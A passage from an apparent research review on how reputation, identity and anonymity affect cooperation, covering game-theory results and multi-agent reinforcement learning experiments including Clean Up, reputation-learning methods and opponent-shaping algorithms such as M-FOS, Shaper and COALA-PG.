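In the 14-player example, the expected number of defectors in the first six rounds is 1, 2, 3.8, 6.8, 10.5 and 13.0. The first defector gets 2 whenever it meets a player who still cooperates, but the chance of this falls from 1 to 0.92, 0.78, 0.55, 0.27 and 0.08. Over the whole game, it can expect to collect about 6.2, less than the 10 it would have collected by cooperating throughout.

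Contagion overcomes anonymity because defection spreads. A returned favour benefits only one player, usually a stranger to the original favour, but an infected player keeps defecting and infects others who do the same, so the damage soon reaches everyone, including the player who began it. The time this takes grows slowly with population size. The number of defectors nearly doubles each round until they are a large part of the population, so a population a thousand times larger needs only about ten more rounds. Wolitzky states that the threat deters defection as long as (1 − δ) log N is small enough, where N is the number of players and δ is the discount factor.

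The threat also has to be credible. A patient player who has just met its first defector may prefer to keep cooperating for a while, because this slows the spread of defection. Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, showed that a milder punishment solves the problem. Wolitzky explains the idea as weakening the punishment until a player who has seen only cooperation is indifferent about being the first to defect. Defecting becomes more attractive as more others defect, so a player who has already met a defector then prefers to defect too. One way to weaken the punishment is to let a public random signal restart cooperation from time to time. With this change, cooperation also survives small amounts of random error.

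Contagion works less well for trust between buyers and sellers. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who expects bad behaviour loses nothing by defecting. But a customer who gets one bad product from an unnamed firm has good reason to think that the other firms are still honest, so should keep buying. Wolitzky describes a fix by Deb and González-Díaz, who start the game with a long phase in which bad behaviour has no consequences until the phase ends. A customer who later gets a bad product can then believe that the bad behaviour began long ago and has already spread.

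### A few committed defectors

Players who always defect threaten contagion more than small random errors do. If one player in ten thousand always defects, a population of a million has a hundred permanent sources of infection. *Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2017) builds on a warning from Ellison. Players who know that such defectors may exist will think it very likely that an outbreak has already begun, even after a long run of cooperative partners. If cooperation is going to collapse anyway, a player protects nothing by cooperating, and d is close to 0.

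Wolitzky and Takuo Sugaya proved a general version of this. If each player has some fixed chance of being an always-defector, however small, every Nash equilibrium in a large enough population gives an average payoff close to that of universal defection. The result holds at any discount factor, so patience doesn't help. Ellison's finding about errors is compatible with this because it fixes the population size and lets errors become rare.

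When players are anonymous, nobody can tell who defected, so a few commitment types who always defect damage the reputation that all players share. In the chain-store game, commitment types instead help an incumbent build a reputation, because entrants know which incumbent was responsible for each fight.

Cooperation can recover if players see some of their partner's own past actions. Heller and Mohlin let each player see a random sample of actions that its current partner took against others. If defecting gains more against a cooperator than against a defector, universal defection is the only robust outcome in their main model, no matter how large the sample. If defecting gains more against a defector, full cooperation can survive with samples of two or more actions. In this cooperative outcome, everyone cooperates after seeing no defections and defects after seeing at least two, and some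 players also defect after seeing one. Punishing a partner with a bad record is then in the punisher's own interest, because that partner is more likely to defect.

### Names that are cheap to replace

A record of past behaviour does little to discipline a player who can abandon it. Friedman and Resnick (1999), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied players who can freely switch to a new name, as people can on many websites and language-model agents often can. Randomly matched players play the same prisoner's dilemma, and everyone can look up the history of every name. In each round, a share s of the players leaves for good and newcomers replace them.

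When names are permanent, players can sustain cooperation by defecting against anyone who broke the rules in the previous round. This threat fails when names are replaceable, because a player can defect, take a new name and be welcomed as a newcomer. The whole population could instead defect after any defection, but then a single player who defects out of malice or by mistake would end cooperation for everyone.

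What remains is to make the welcome worse. Friedman and Resnick call this paying dues: newcomers cooperate with established players, who sometimes defect against them. The dues have to be just high enough that defecting and starting again doesn't pay. A defection gains 1. The player then survives to the next round with probability 1 − s. If veterans defect against newcomers with probability q, being a newcomer in that round costs it q(2 − s) on average, partly because newcomers pay dues and partly because only veterans collect them. The gain and the expected loss are equal when

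q = 1 / ((1 − s)(2 − s))

If a fraction s = 0.1 of the players leave each round, veterans have to defect against newcomers about 58 per cent of the time. The average payoff per round is then 1 − s/(2 − s), or about 0.95, compared with 1 under permanent names. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where players sometimes make mistakes, no equilibrium gives an appreciably higher average payoff. Veterans have to defect even against honest newcomers because they cannot distinguish them from old offenders.

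Names that are easy to replace therefore protect players with bad records more than they harm players with good ones. A player with a good record has every reason to keep its name, but one with a bad record can start afresh and lose no more than the dues. An entry fee could replace the dues, but a fee high enough to deter rich players may keep poor ones out. Friedman and Resnick prefer an intermediary that certifies one name per person in each community. This can restore cooperation to the level that permanent names allow, and with the right encryption the intermediary need not know which name belongs to whom.

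### Lasting partners in simulations and the laboratory

In *Beyond Geography*, Axelrod, Riolo and Cohen tested whether lasting partners are enough to sustain cooperation without a close-knit neighbourhood. They simulated 256 agents, each playing four-move prisoner's dilemmas with four neighbours. An agent's strategy consisted of its probabilities of cooperating on the first move, after its partner cooperated, and after its partner defected. At the end of each period, an agent copied its most successful neighbour if that neighbour had done better, with some errors and random changes.

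Mutual defection scored 1 per move and mutual cooperation 3. When the program drew new neighbours at random every period, the average score over the last 1,000 of 2,500 periods was 1.10. When it drew them at random once and then kept them, the average was 2.58, about the same as the 2.56 for agents placed side by side on a grid. All 30 runs with fixed random neighbours passed a score of 2.3, after 26 periods on average. Only one of the 30 runs with changing neighbours did, and its score immediately fell back.

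These agents did not build reputations in the usual sense, because they did not remember neighbours from one period to the next. Their strategies responded only to a partner's last move within a four-move game. Lasting links probably helped because agents copied their neighbours, so reciprocal strategies kept meeting other reciprocal strategies. The price-setters that Arslan and colleagues trained also gained from keeping the same partner when they could not see its prices. Such a gain is therefore weak evidence that agents have learned to take a partner's expectations into account.

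Duffy and Ochs ran the comparison with people, using the game and the numbers from the 14-player example (in units of ten cents). They checked that with these numbers contagious punishment is an equilibrium for any even-sized group of up to 30, so their subjects could in theory have cooperated as strangers. Over four sessions of each kind, however, people who changed partners every round cooperated 7.5 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for those who kept the same partner until a game ended.

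The difference in cooperation between fixed and random partners came from experience. In the first round, cooperation was 48 per cent with fixed partners and 43 per cent with random ones, which is not a significant difference. With fixed partners, it then rose from 46 per cent in the first half of a session to 63 per cent in the second. With random partners, it fell from 10.5 to 4.5 per cent. Under random matching, groups of six cooperated no more than groups of 14, even though defection would spread back to the player who started it much sooner in the smaller groups. When the researchers switched a group from fixed to random partners halfway through, cooperation collapsed at once, and when they switched in the other direction, it rose just as quickly.

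Duffy and Ochs also told some randomly matched players what their current partner had done in the previous round. Cooperation still averaged below 20 per cent. They conclude that how players are matched matters more than information about a partner's history, although one past action with no name attached is very little information.

### The Clean Up experiments

The most direct test of identity in trained agents uses Clean Up, a grid game with an orchard and a river. Five players earn points by collecting apples. As pollution builds up in the river, apples grow more slowly and eventually stop growing. Players can clean the river, but it lies away from the orchard, so a player who cleans gives up apples while the others keep collecting them. McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021) first reported the study in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*.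 Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reported it again, with a revised interpretation, in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*.

The researchers trained 120 agents for each of two conditions. Every agent had its own network, and each 1,000-step episode grouped five agents at random. In the identifiable condition, an agent could see how much each member of its group had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the program degraded this information. The 2021 paper describes the change as a limit on how far an agent could see others' contributions, and the 2025 paper as heavy noise.

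The agents did not learn from apples alone. Their reward at each step was

r = rₑ + rᵢ

rᵢ = −α max(c̄ − c, 0) − β max(c − c̄, 0)

Here rₑ is the reward from the game, mostly apples, and rᵢ is a penalty the researchers built in. The agent's own recent cleaning is c, and c̄ is the group's observed or estimated average. Each agent had its own α, between 2.4 and 3.0, and β, between 0.16 and 0.20. An agent whose c was 1 below the average therefore lost about 2.7 points per step, nearly the value of three apples, while an agent 1 above it lost only about 0.18. The measure c started at zero in every episode and faded by 3 per cent per step, so the weight of an act of cleaning halved in about 23 steps.

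For comparison, 120 people played in 24 groups of five. Each group played seven two-minute episodes in each condition, with half the groups starting in each. In the identifiable condition, every player had a different colour and a bar on the screen showed each player's recent cleaning. In the anonymous condition, the other players all looked alike and people saw only their own bar. These were the averages per episode:

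| | Agents, identifiable | Agents, anonymous | People, identifiable | People, anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group's total points | 604 | 339 | 1,227 | 982 |
| Steps the group spent cleaning | 422 | 299 | 396 | 337 |
| Turn-taking (0 to 1) | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

The point totals for agents and people are not comparable, because the human version had longer episodes and different growth rates. Within each population, though, identifiability raised all three measures, increasing points by 78 per cent for agents and 25 per cent for people. The turn-taking score runs from 0, when one player made every trip to the river, to 1, when all five rotated. Groups that took turns more also earned more points. Neither agents nor people responded to identifiability by dividing the river into territories. Hughes and colleagues suggest that turn-taking is easier to discover, because seeing a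 cleaner leave the river reliably indicates that someone else will soon be needed there.

The built-in penalty limits what the results can show about the origin of reputation-building. It applies as soon as an agent falls behind, so cleaning can be worthwhile even if nobody treats the agent better for it. In the investment condition, the penalty offsets the cost c of the investment and adds nothing to the later benefits. Hughes and colleagues defend it as a model of a human motive that may be beneficial in the long run. Because they supplied that motive themselves, the study shows that identity lets agents act on a reputational motive, not that training produces one. Hughes and colleagues also note that most multi-agent learning algorithms do not cooperate in Clean Up. Without a suitable objective, identity labels may even do harm, as in experiments by Weis and colleagues where the labels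 led to defection.

The penalty also depends on an agent's comparison of itself with the group, not on how the others evaluate it. Degrading the information about contributions makes that comparison less accurate, which could reduce cleaning even if no agent responded to another's record. By the end of training, the penalty was small next to the reward from apples, so Hughes and colleagues think it worked mainly by helping the agents discover cleaning policies they would not otherwise have found.

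The human players had their own motives. On a seven-point scale, their concern about what others thought of their cleaning averaged 4.0 in the identifiable condition and 1.8 in the anonymous one. They also stayed in the same group for all 14 episodes, so their reputations could carry over between episodes, whereas the agents' contribution scores could not. But the identifiable condition gave players both distinct colours and a running display of everyone's cleaning, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of recognising players from that of seeing what each had done.

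## What partners can see of an agent's past

A name helps an agent only if partners attach a record to it and act on that record. Suppose an agent refuses to help someone. For the refusal to hurt the agent later, an observer has to notice it, judge it by some rule and store the verdict as a score. The score then has to reach the next partner and change how that partner treats the agent. If any of these steps fails, d in the investment condition is 0, because later partners behave as they would anyway.

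Researchers usually study this chain in the donation game, in which a donor decides whether to give up c so that a recipient gains a larger amount, b. When two players are each both donor and recipient in the same round, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The version in the previous section had c = 1 and b = 2.

### Rules for judging

Under image scoring, the simplest judging rule, an agent gets a good reputation for helping and a bad one for refusing, whoever the recipient is. Stern judging also takes the recipient's reputation into account. An agent gets a good reputation for helping a recipient in good standing or refusing one in bad standing, and a bad reputation for doing the reverse.

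Suppose Bob has a bad name because he refused to help a well-regarded neighbour, and Alice now refuses to help Bob. Image scoring gives Alice a bad name too. Stern judging gives her a good one, because it treats her refusal as justified. If she helps Bob instead, the two verdicts swap. Two other common rules fall between these:

| What the donor does | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging | Shunning |
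|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | good | good | good | good |
| Refuses a good recipient | bad | bad | bad | bad |
| Helps a bad recipient | good | good | bad | bad |
| Refuses a bad recipient | bad | good | good | bad |

The rules differ only in how they judge conduct towards people with a bad name, but this turns out to decide whether cooperation lasts. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, worked out when learners will keep helping good partners under image scoring. In their model, an agent sees its partner's name with probability q and otherwise assumes that it is good. An agent that refuses a good partner saves c now, but its next partner sees the bad name with probability q and withholds b. Helping is therefore worthwhile if

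γqb > c

This is the investment condition with w = γ (the discount factor), m = 1, d = q and v = b. With b = 2, c = 1 and γ = 0.9, it holds only if partners see the name at least 56 per cent of the time. In a simulation with b = 5, c = 1 and q = 0.9, 100 Q-learners that initially refused everyone learned to help good partners.

However, Geng and colleagues had fixed one part of the agents' behaviour, so that they always refused bad partners. Under image scoring, an agent free to choose would not do this. Refusing a bad partner saves c and loses γqb, just as refusing a good one does, so whenever an agent gains by helping good partners, it also gains by helping bad ones. But if everyone helps bad partners, agents have no reason to avoid a bad reputation. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, likewise attribute the instability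 of image scoring to the damage that agents do to their own reputations by refusing defectors.

Stern judging and simple standing solve this problem, because an agent that refuses a bad partner saves c and keeps its good reputation. Both belong to the "leading eight", eight pairings of a judging rule with a strategy that sustain cooperation in evolutionary models. Geng and colleagues show that all eight are stable for learners if γ > c/b and agents almost always see each other's reputations. A separate punishment, such as a fine, could also help, since an agent could then punish a defector without a refusal on its own record. Dasgupta and Musolesi found that direct punishment promoted cooperation more effectively when agents could also choose their partners and see reputations.

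A longer-lasting record can make up for partners who seldom check it. In the calculation above, an agent's name reflects only its latest act, so it can repair a bad name by helping once. With b = 2, c = 1, γ = 0.9 and q = 0.3, an agent that refuses to help loses 0.54 in future help, which is less than the 1 it saves. If the refusal stayed on record for three encounters whatever the agent did next, the agent would lose 0.6 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73), or about 1.46, and would be worse off for refusing.

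### Learning what a score means and why to want one

Learning agents start without any assumption that a score of 1 means "good". Suppose a program assigns scores of 1 and 0 by stern judging. If all agents help partners marked 1 and refuse those marked 0, they all earn 1s and everyone cooperates. If they all help partners marked 0 and refuse those marked 1, they all earn 0s and everyone still cooperates. Cooperation breaks down when some agents follow the first convention and others follow the second.

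Agents also have to learn to maintain good scores, which is worthwhile only if others already act on those scores. If everyone else refuses to help regardless of score, an agent that gives up reward to earn a good score gets nothing in return. Universal refusal is therefore an equilibrium under any judging rule.

Anastassacos, Hailes and colleagues tested whether learners could overcome both problems in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*. A central program scored ten Q-learners by stern judging, with an error rate of one in a thousand, over 10,000 episodes of 200 random encounters each. When b was five times c, the agents cooperated barely more than under an ineffective judging rule. Evolutionary models, in which agents copy successful peers, predict about 70 per cent cooperation in the same conditions. Even when b was ten times c, the Q-learners reached only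 about 40 per cent.

The researchers tried two remedies, both with b five times c. In one, they added agents with a fixed policy of helping only partners marked 1. When these agents made up a fifth of the population, the learners reliably came to cooperate. The learners adopted the same policy rather than helping everyone, because stern judging marks down anyone who helps a bad partner.

The other remedy changed each agent's reward to a mixture of its actual payoff and the payoff it would have got from playing against itself. This made cooperation attractive but did not make agents agree on what the scores meant. They sometimes split between the two opposite conventions, and cooperation peaked at about 75 per cent. With both remedies, cooperation reached at least 90 per cent even when fixed agents made up only 5 per cent of the population.

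The task became much harder when the learners also had to judge each other. After each encounter, a randomly drawn agent scored both players and received no reward for doing so. Without help, the population learned to refuse everyone, and the scores became meaningless. When half the population were fixed agents, the learners cooperated only 30 per cent of the time, but adding the mixed reward raised this to 80 per cent. In three quarters of cases they settled on image scoring, the rule that should be unstable. It may have lasted because half the population refused bad partners regardless of the effect on their own scores, much as Geng and colleagues' agents did.

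### Why the first results were so poor

Chiva Gil (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In a population of 500 Q-learners, the norms stern judging and simple standing both led to cooperation without fixed agents or extra rewards, whereas image scoring and shunning led to mutual defection. Cooperation spread suddenly once enough agents treated partners with good and bad reputations differently, and stern judging needed fewer such agents than simple standing.

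The contrast may be due to what the agents could observe. Chiva Gil's agents saw their own score as well as their partner's, and Chiva Gil reports that the choice of observations was crucial. The 2021 paper's description of its Q-learning rule lists only the partner's score. If an agent can't observe its own score, helping and refusing lead to the same next observed situation, so the Q-learning update gives no value to a good reputation. It is unclear how much of the earlier failure this explains, since those learners did cooperate once they had fixed partners.

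The learning rule also matters. Chiva Gil found that noisier updates made it easier for a population to reach the tipping point. Geng and colleagues found a similar effect in the stag hunt, a game in which each player does best by matching the other's choice to cooperate or defect. Agents that learned from smaller batches of experience escaped mutual defection sooner, because small batches make updates noisier. A working reputation system turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, so noise can help agents escape mutual defection there too, without giving them a new incentive.

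Even an agent surrounded by partners who already act on scores may fail to learn that its own score matters. Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, trace the difficulty to the route the benefit takes. The effect of an agent's weights on the help it later receives is a product of four sensitivities:

∂help/∂score × ∂score/∂verdict × ∂verdict/∂act × ∂act/∂weights

Each factor corresponds to a link in the chain from an act to a partner's response. The full calculation adds up many products of these factors, because a change in one agent's score also changes how partners treat other agents, which changes those agents' scores. Ordinary reinforcement learning never computes these terms and has to detect their combined effect in noisy returns.

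Lin and colleagues placed one learner among partners with fixed policies. Some partners helped more when both their own reputation and the learner's were high, and others never helped. Four existing methods learned to ignore the partner's reputation, and the two whose policies the paper plots gave almost nothing. The proposed method uses only public observations to learn models of how the others act and judge, then calculates the gradient through the whole episode. It earned 99 per cent of the full-cooperation benchmark. When each pair met only once in each role, so that a favour could be returned only through reputation, it earned 79 per cent. Because the partners did not learn, the experiment does not show how a population would start using reputation scores.

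### Adding reputation to the reward

A designer can avoid the long route by making a good name rewarding in itself. Ren, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a method called LR2 (Learning with Reputation Reward). It trains each agent on

reward = game payoff × [β + (1 − β)P]

where P is the agent's reputation, between 0 and 1, and β sets how much of the payoff is independent of reputation. LR2 has no built-in judging rule. Each agent learns a second policy for scoring its neighbours, which the algorithm trains on what happens after those neighbours have updated their own behaviour.

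Ren and colleagues trained 400 agents on a grid, in episodes of 20 steps, with each agent playing its four neighbours. Mutual cooperation paid 1 and mutual defection 0. The share of agents that cooperated at the end depended on whether reputation was visible and whether it was part of the reward:

| | Mild dilemma (lone defector 1.1, lone cooperator −0.1) | Harsher dilemma (1.3 and −0.3) |
|---|---|---|
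| Agents see only past actions | 0% | 0% |
| Agents see reputations, ordinary reward | 95% | 0% |
| LR2 | 100% | 98% |

Seeing reputations was nearly enough for agents to cooperate in the mild dilemma, but in the harsher one they needed the altered reward. The designers therefore supplied part of the incentive to cooperate, as with the built-in penalty in Clean Up.

The formula also has the awkward side effect that a better reputation increases losses as well as gains. If β is one half and an agent loses 0.3 by helping a defector, its reward falls by the full 0.3 if its reputation is perfect, but by only 0.15 if its reputation is 0. LR2 was among the methods that failed in Lin and colleagues' tests. Ren and colleagues' agents had fixed neighbours and formed clusters of cooperators, which may have protected them from such losses.

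*Emergence of cooperation* (2026) uses reputation to set how much weight agents give to different sources of information as they learn, without changing the reward for cooperating.

### Learning to judge from game rewards alone

*Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents COOPER, a method with no preset rule for judging agents and no reward for reputation. Ten agents on a network play the donation game in random pairs over 50-step episodes. Each agent keeps a private score between −1 and 1 for every other agent, and all scores start each episode at 0.

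At every step, an agent combines its own scores with those its neighbours on the network share, chooses an action based on its partner's score, and then revises that score using their last two encounters. In training, the revision comes before the choice of action. The choice then depends on the revised score, so the game reward can adjust the judging rule along with the policy. However, the score used in training already reflects the action being evaluated, information the agent does not have during play.

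With b = 0.5 and c = 0.3, COOPER agents cooperated 73 per cent of the time on a network with a few highly connected hubs. In an easier game with c = 0.1, Song and colleagues found that agents trained with PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, ended up defecting, and that LR2 agents cooperated less than COOPER agents. In another test, a single COOPER agent joined a population that helped only partners with scores above 0.5. It kept cooperating until the others began to help it, and then they began to help one another.

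These results depend on the set-up. Given the same amount of training, cooperation fell to 40 per cent with 30 agents and to 34 per cent with 60. It fell to 38 per cent when all scores started at 1, and to 47 per cent when agents could lie about the scores they shared. Cooperation did not emerge without the module that revises scores after an encounter.

COOPER agents build and use their reputations within a single episode. An episode lasts 50 steps, and in that time an agent meets each of its nine partners five or six times. A good score earned at step 10 can bring help for the next 40 steps, but one earned at step 50 brings none because the episode then resets.

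The rule that the agents learned on fully connected networks also differs from ordinary reputation. Helping an agent *lowers* that agent's score by about 1, and refusing to help raises it by about 1. Agents help partners with scores above −0.3 and refuse those below −0.6, so the score works more like a record of favours owed. Two agents that start at 0 help each other, which sends both scores to −1. They then refuse each other, which returns both scores to 0, and the cycle repeats, with each agent earning 0.2 every two steps.

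Song and colleagues argue that this policy is a Nash equilibrium. In their example, one agent refuses at the first step and then returns to the rule. It gains 0.5, then loses 0.3 by helping its partner, ending with the same 0.2. But their simplified rules do not deter an agent that always refuses. Its score drops to −1 each time it receives help and returns to 0 each time its partner refuses, so it gains 0.5 every two steps and never loses the 0.3. The trained agents cooperate with one another, but a persistent defector would do better under these rules.

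### Practice against past versions

*Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (Baker, 2020) used varied training conditions to give agents an incentive to work out from a partner's behaviour whether it was a friend or a rival. In each training episode, the program made agents share random amounts of their rewards and gave each agent only a noisy indication of who was sharing with whom. In the tests, every agent received only its own reward.

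In the reputation experiment, two of three agents played a prisoner's dilemma at each step while all three watched. Episodes lasted 20 steps on average. One test kept an agent out of the game until the last step, when it faced a partner that had either always cooperated or always defected against the third agent. Agents trained with uncertainty about how rewards were shared usually treated the two kinds of partner differently, even though they had never played them. Agents trained on selfish rewards, or with no uncertainty about the sharing, did not.

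A harder test required an agent to remember a partner over several encounters. The agent first played a cooperative partner, then watched that partner play another that always defected, and finally played both. Ideally, it would cooperate with the first and defect against the second. In some training runs, agents cooperated with the first partner up to 60 per cent more. Only agents that had often played past versions of themselves, and had trained with uncertainty about the sharing, learned to track reputations at all.

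Baker suggests that past versions helped by making opponents more varied. When every opponent runs the latest policy, they all behave much alike, so remembering one opponent's history does little to help an agent predict what it will do next. A version from early in training may defect constantly, while a later one may cooperate or reciprocate. Each keeps its policy for the whole episode, so its early moves help predict its later ones. Past versions have a role like that of the commitment types in the chain-store game.

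Baker later found that reputation emerged much more reliably when some agents in training gained from others' losses, which fits this explanation because such training includes hostile opponents. The tests mainly measure whether agents use other agents' records. An agent that does this gives its partners a reason to protect their own reputations, but the tests did not isolate whether those partners would give up reward to do so.

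## Objectives that span several episodes

An ordinary policy-gradient learner gets no credit for changing its partner's weights, because the benefit comes in later episodes, which its return doesn't include. FURTHER solves this by removing the boundary between episodes. Another solution is to keep the boundary and add up the agent's returns from several episodes.

Write θ for the agent's weights and φₑ for its partner's weights during episode e. An ordinary learner tries to increase its expected return within that episode,

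J(θ, φₑ) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

and treats φₑ as fixed. A meta-learner tries to increase the total over a trial, which is a series of E episodes with the same learning partner:

J(θ, φ₁) + J(θ, φ₂) + … + J(θ, φ_E), where φₑ₊₁ = φₑ + α∇V(θ, φₑ)

The partner makes the same update as the naive learner described earlier. From the second episode on, θ affects each term both directly and through what the partner learned from earlier episodes. In the investment condition, w rises from 0 to about 1 for encounters in later episodes of the same trial, but stays at 0 for anything after the trial.

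In the earlier example, the incumbent's fight in the last town of an episode lowers its payoff by 1 and raises its payoff in the next episode by 3. A trial objective counts both effects, so the fight is worth 2 instead of −1. If the fight comes in the last episode of the trial, it is worth −1 again, so an agent that can tell the trial is ending has a reason to exploit any goodwill it has left.

Opponent shaping means acting to steer what another agent learns, and an agent trained to do this is called a shaper. The trial is an outer loop around the partner's ordinary learning. Population-based training is a different kind of outer loop that replaces the worst of many learners with copies of the best.

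### One trial, step by step

Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, set out the procedure for a method called Shaper:

1. The program draws a new partner and clears the shaper's memory.
2. The two agents play one episode.
3. The partner updates its weights using that episode. The program adds the shaper's return to the trial total but leaves the shaper's weights alone.
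4. The game restarts and the program clears the partner's memory. The partner's new weights and the shaper's memory carry over, and the two play again.
5. After the last episode, the algorithm updates the shaper's weights to increase the trial total. A new trial then begins with a new partner.

When an episode ends, the state of the world resets for the shaper, but its memory and its sum of rewards carry over. Its weights stay fixed during a trial, so it can adjust to its partner only by using what it remembers.

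Khan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of memory. History covers the current episode, and an agent needs it to return a favour or punish a defection. Context covers the trial's earlier episodes, and an agent can use it to tell how its partner is changing, for example how quickly it learns. Shaper keeps both in one recurrent network, which carries a running summary from step to step. The program clears this summary only when the trial ends.

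The researchers tested what context adds by wiping Shaper's memory after every episode. They used matching pennies, in which one player wins 1 from the other if their coins match and loses 1 if they differ. A partner can learn to beat any fixed pattern, so a shaper has to keep changing its play as the partner learns. With episodes of two rounds, Shaper earned 0.5 per round with its full memory and 0 when its memory was wiped. With episodes of 100 rounds, it earned 0.5 either way. A long episode seems to contain enough evidence about the partner that the agent doesn't need to remember earlier ones.

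In another test, the partner in a prisoner's dilemma stopped learning after two episodes. The best response is then to stop trying to influence the partner's learning and exploit its fixed policy. Shaper did this and scored −0.8 per round, compared with −1.25 for a version without context.

### Results for M-FOS and Shaper

Shaper simplifies Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), an earlier method by Lu and colleagues that uses two policies. An inner policy plays the game, and after each episode an outer policy chooses the inner policy for the next one. In simple games such as the prisoner's dilemma, the outer policy receives the exact policies that both players used in the last episode. It then sets the next inner policy's five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. In a larger grid game, M-FOS receives only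 the record of play from the last episode.

Over trials of 100 episodes, M-FOS scored −0.51 per round in the prisoner's dilemma against a naive learner, which scored −2.14. Mutual cooperation would have given each player −1 and mutual defection −2, so the naive learner did worse than if both had always defected. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until its partner was cooperating enough. It then alternated between outright defection and a policy close to extortion, under which the partner still gains by cooperating but M-FOS takes most of the benefit. The naive learner adjusts only a little after each episode, so it was always responding to a policy M-FOS had already dropped.

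Khan and colleagues estimated returns from sampled play instead of calculating them exactly. In their version, Shaper scored −0.1 and its partner −2.8, while M-FOS scored −0.6 and its partner −2.3. They trained Shaper with evolution strategies, which test many small random changes to the weights and move towards those that raise the total reward over the trial. They then tested Shaper against new naive learners, so its success did not depend on having trained with the same partner.

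Shaping can also benefit both sides. Khan and colleagues tested a grid game in which agents collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins and then play a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent cooperates with a probability equal to the fraction of its coins that are "cooperate" coins. Two naive learners earned 5.6 each per episode. With Shaper, the two players earned 22.4 and 21.5. M-FOS earned 15.5 and its partner 23.9.

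However, Shaper got these results partly by controlling what its partner could do. Early in a trial, it picked up nearly all the coins, especially the defect coins. Its partner earned some reward from the cooperate coins that were left and learned to collect more of them. In the Coin Game, a popular test in which players can take each other's coins, shapers could grab every coin before a new partner reached it, which stopped the partner from learning much. A shaper with no memory did about as well there as Shaper, because an agent can often infer what has just happened from the positions of players and coins. High scores in the Coin Game are therefore weak evidence that an agent can use a partner's past actions.

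### Benefits that arrive in parallel games

A partner usually plays a batch of B games in parallel and averages what it learns from them, so an action in one game has only a small effect on its update. But the updated partner then plays in all B games, so the small effect appears in every one of them.

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, derived a learning rule that accounts for this, called COALA-PG. It gives each action the credit

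(1/B) × (rest of this episode in this game + all later episodes in all B games)

Suppose B is 16, and a fight lowers the incumbent's payoff by 1 now but raises it by 0.1 in every game of the next episode. The total gain is 1.6, so the fight is worthwhile. An algorithm that follows each game separately would compare the loss of 1 with a gain of 0.1 in the same game, and would learn not to fight. This is an unusual form of the problem of m in the investment condition. The same learner receives the whole benefit, but most of it arrives in games that the algorithm does not connect with the fight.

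M-FOS gives the current episode too much weight for a similar reason, according to Meulemans and colleagues. When they trained recurrent networks with the M-FOS rule in a mixed group of naive learners and other shapers, the whole group defected. With COALA-PG, the shapers extorted the naive learners and cooperated with each other. They were not told whom they were facing and relied only on their own record of play over the trial. Shaper may avoid the credit problem because evolution strategies score an entire trial, across all the parallel games, without attributing rewards to individual actions.

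COALA-PG again outperformed the other methods in a two-player version of Clean Up, where a player could also "zap" the other, freezing them for a while. COALA-PG agents taught naive partners to zap less and clean more. The naive partners still earned more than they did alongside agents trained by the other methods.

In the prisoner's dilemma, COALA-PG agents spent the early episodes of a trial teaching naive partners to cooperate and the last ones exploiting them. This is expected when w drops to 0 at the end of the trial, and it resembles the closing phase of the chain-store game. Learners don't always find such an endgame, as the price-setters that held their prices to the last period show.

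### When two shapers meet

A shaper trained only on naive learners learns to exploit them, so two such agents may try to exploit each other. To address this, Lu and colleagues first trained M-FOS only with naive learners, then gradually replaced them with other M-FOS agents. By the end of training, M-FOS scored −1.01 against itself, almost exactly the payoff for mutual cooperation, and its policies were close to tit-for-tat.

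Meulemans and colleagues argue that naive learners matter because they push a shaper from defection towards extortion. An agent that always defects against a naive learner can do better by rewarding it for cooperating. When two extorting agents meet, each does better by giving way a little, which pushes both towards cooperation. In a group made up only of shapers, every agent updates only at the end of a trial, so an agent that starts out defecting never sees a partner become more cooperative during the trial in response to better treatment. These groups stayed in mutual defection, while mixed groups came to cooperate.

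A longer horizon did not always help. Meulemans and colleagues also studied LOLA, an earlier method that calculates how an agent's policy will affect its partner's next few updates. Two LOLA agents cooperated when they looked a few updates ahead, but when they looked many updates ahead, each tried to extort the other and both earned less. LOLA assumes that its partner is a naive learner, and the further ahead it looks, the more its predictions diverge from the behavior of the real partner, which is also a LOLA agent.

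In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. Lu and colleagues set the payoff for a crash at −100, with a gain or loss of only 1 when one driver gives way. LOLA agents soon learned to drive straight at their partners, which worked well against naive learners, but they averaged −86 against each other. M-FOS scored −0.94 against LOLA, which scored 0.87, because M-FOS started each trial with a random policy and LOLA was locked into going straight after one update. When M-FOS could choose its opening policy too, it scored 0.5 and LOLA scored −1.5.

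### Learning the update rule itself

The methods described so far produce an agent with fixed weights that uses its memory to steer a partner. DUOS, a 2026 method by Lee and colleagues, instead produces a rule for updating an agent's policy. Each lifetime begins with a random policy, which the rule updates after every 20-round match.

The rule uses the agent's own record of play in five situations, which are the opening move and the four possible outcomes of the previous round. For each situation, the record includes how often it arose, how often the partner cooperated, how likely the agent was to cooperate, and how much the agent earned. A network combines this record with the agent's payoffs and a memory of earlier matches to determine how much to raise or lower the agent's probability of cooperating in each situation. After training, the rule needs no access to the partner's policy, weights,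 payoffs or learning method.

A training lifetime contains 100 matches. Its score is

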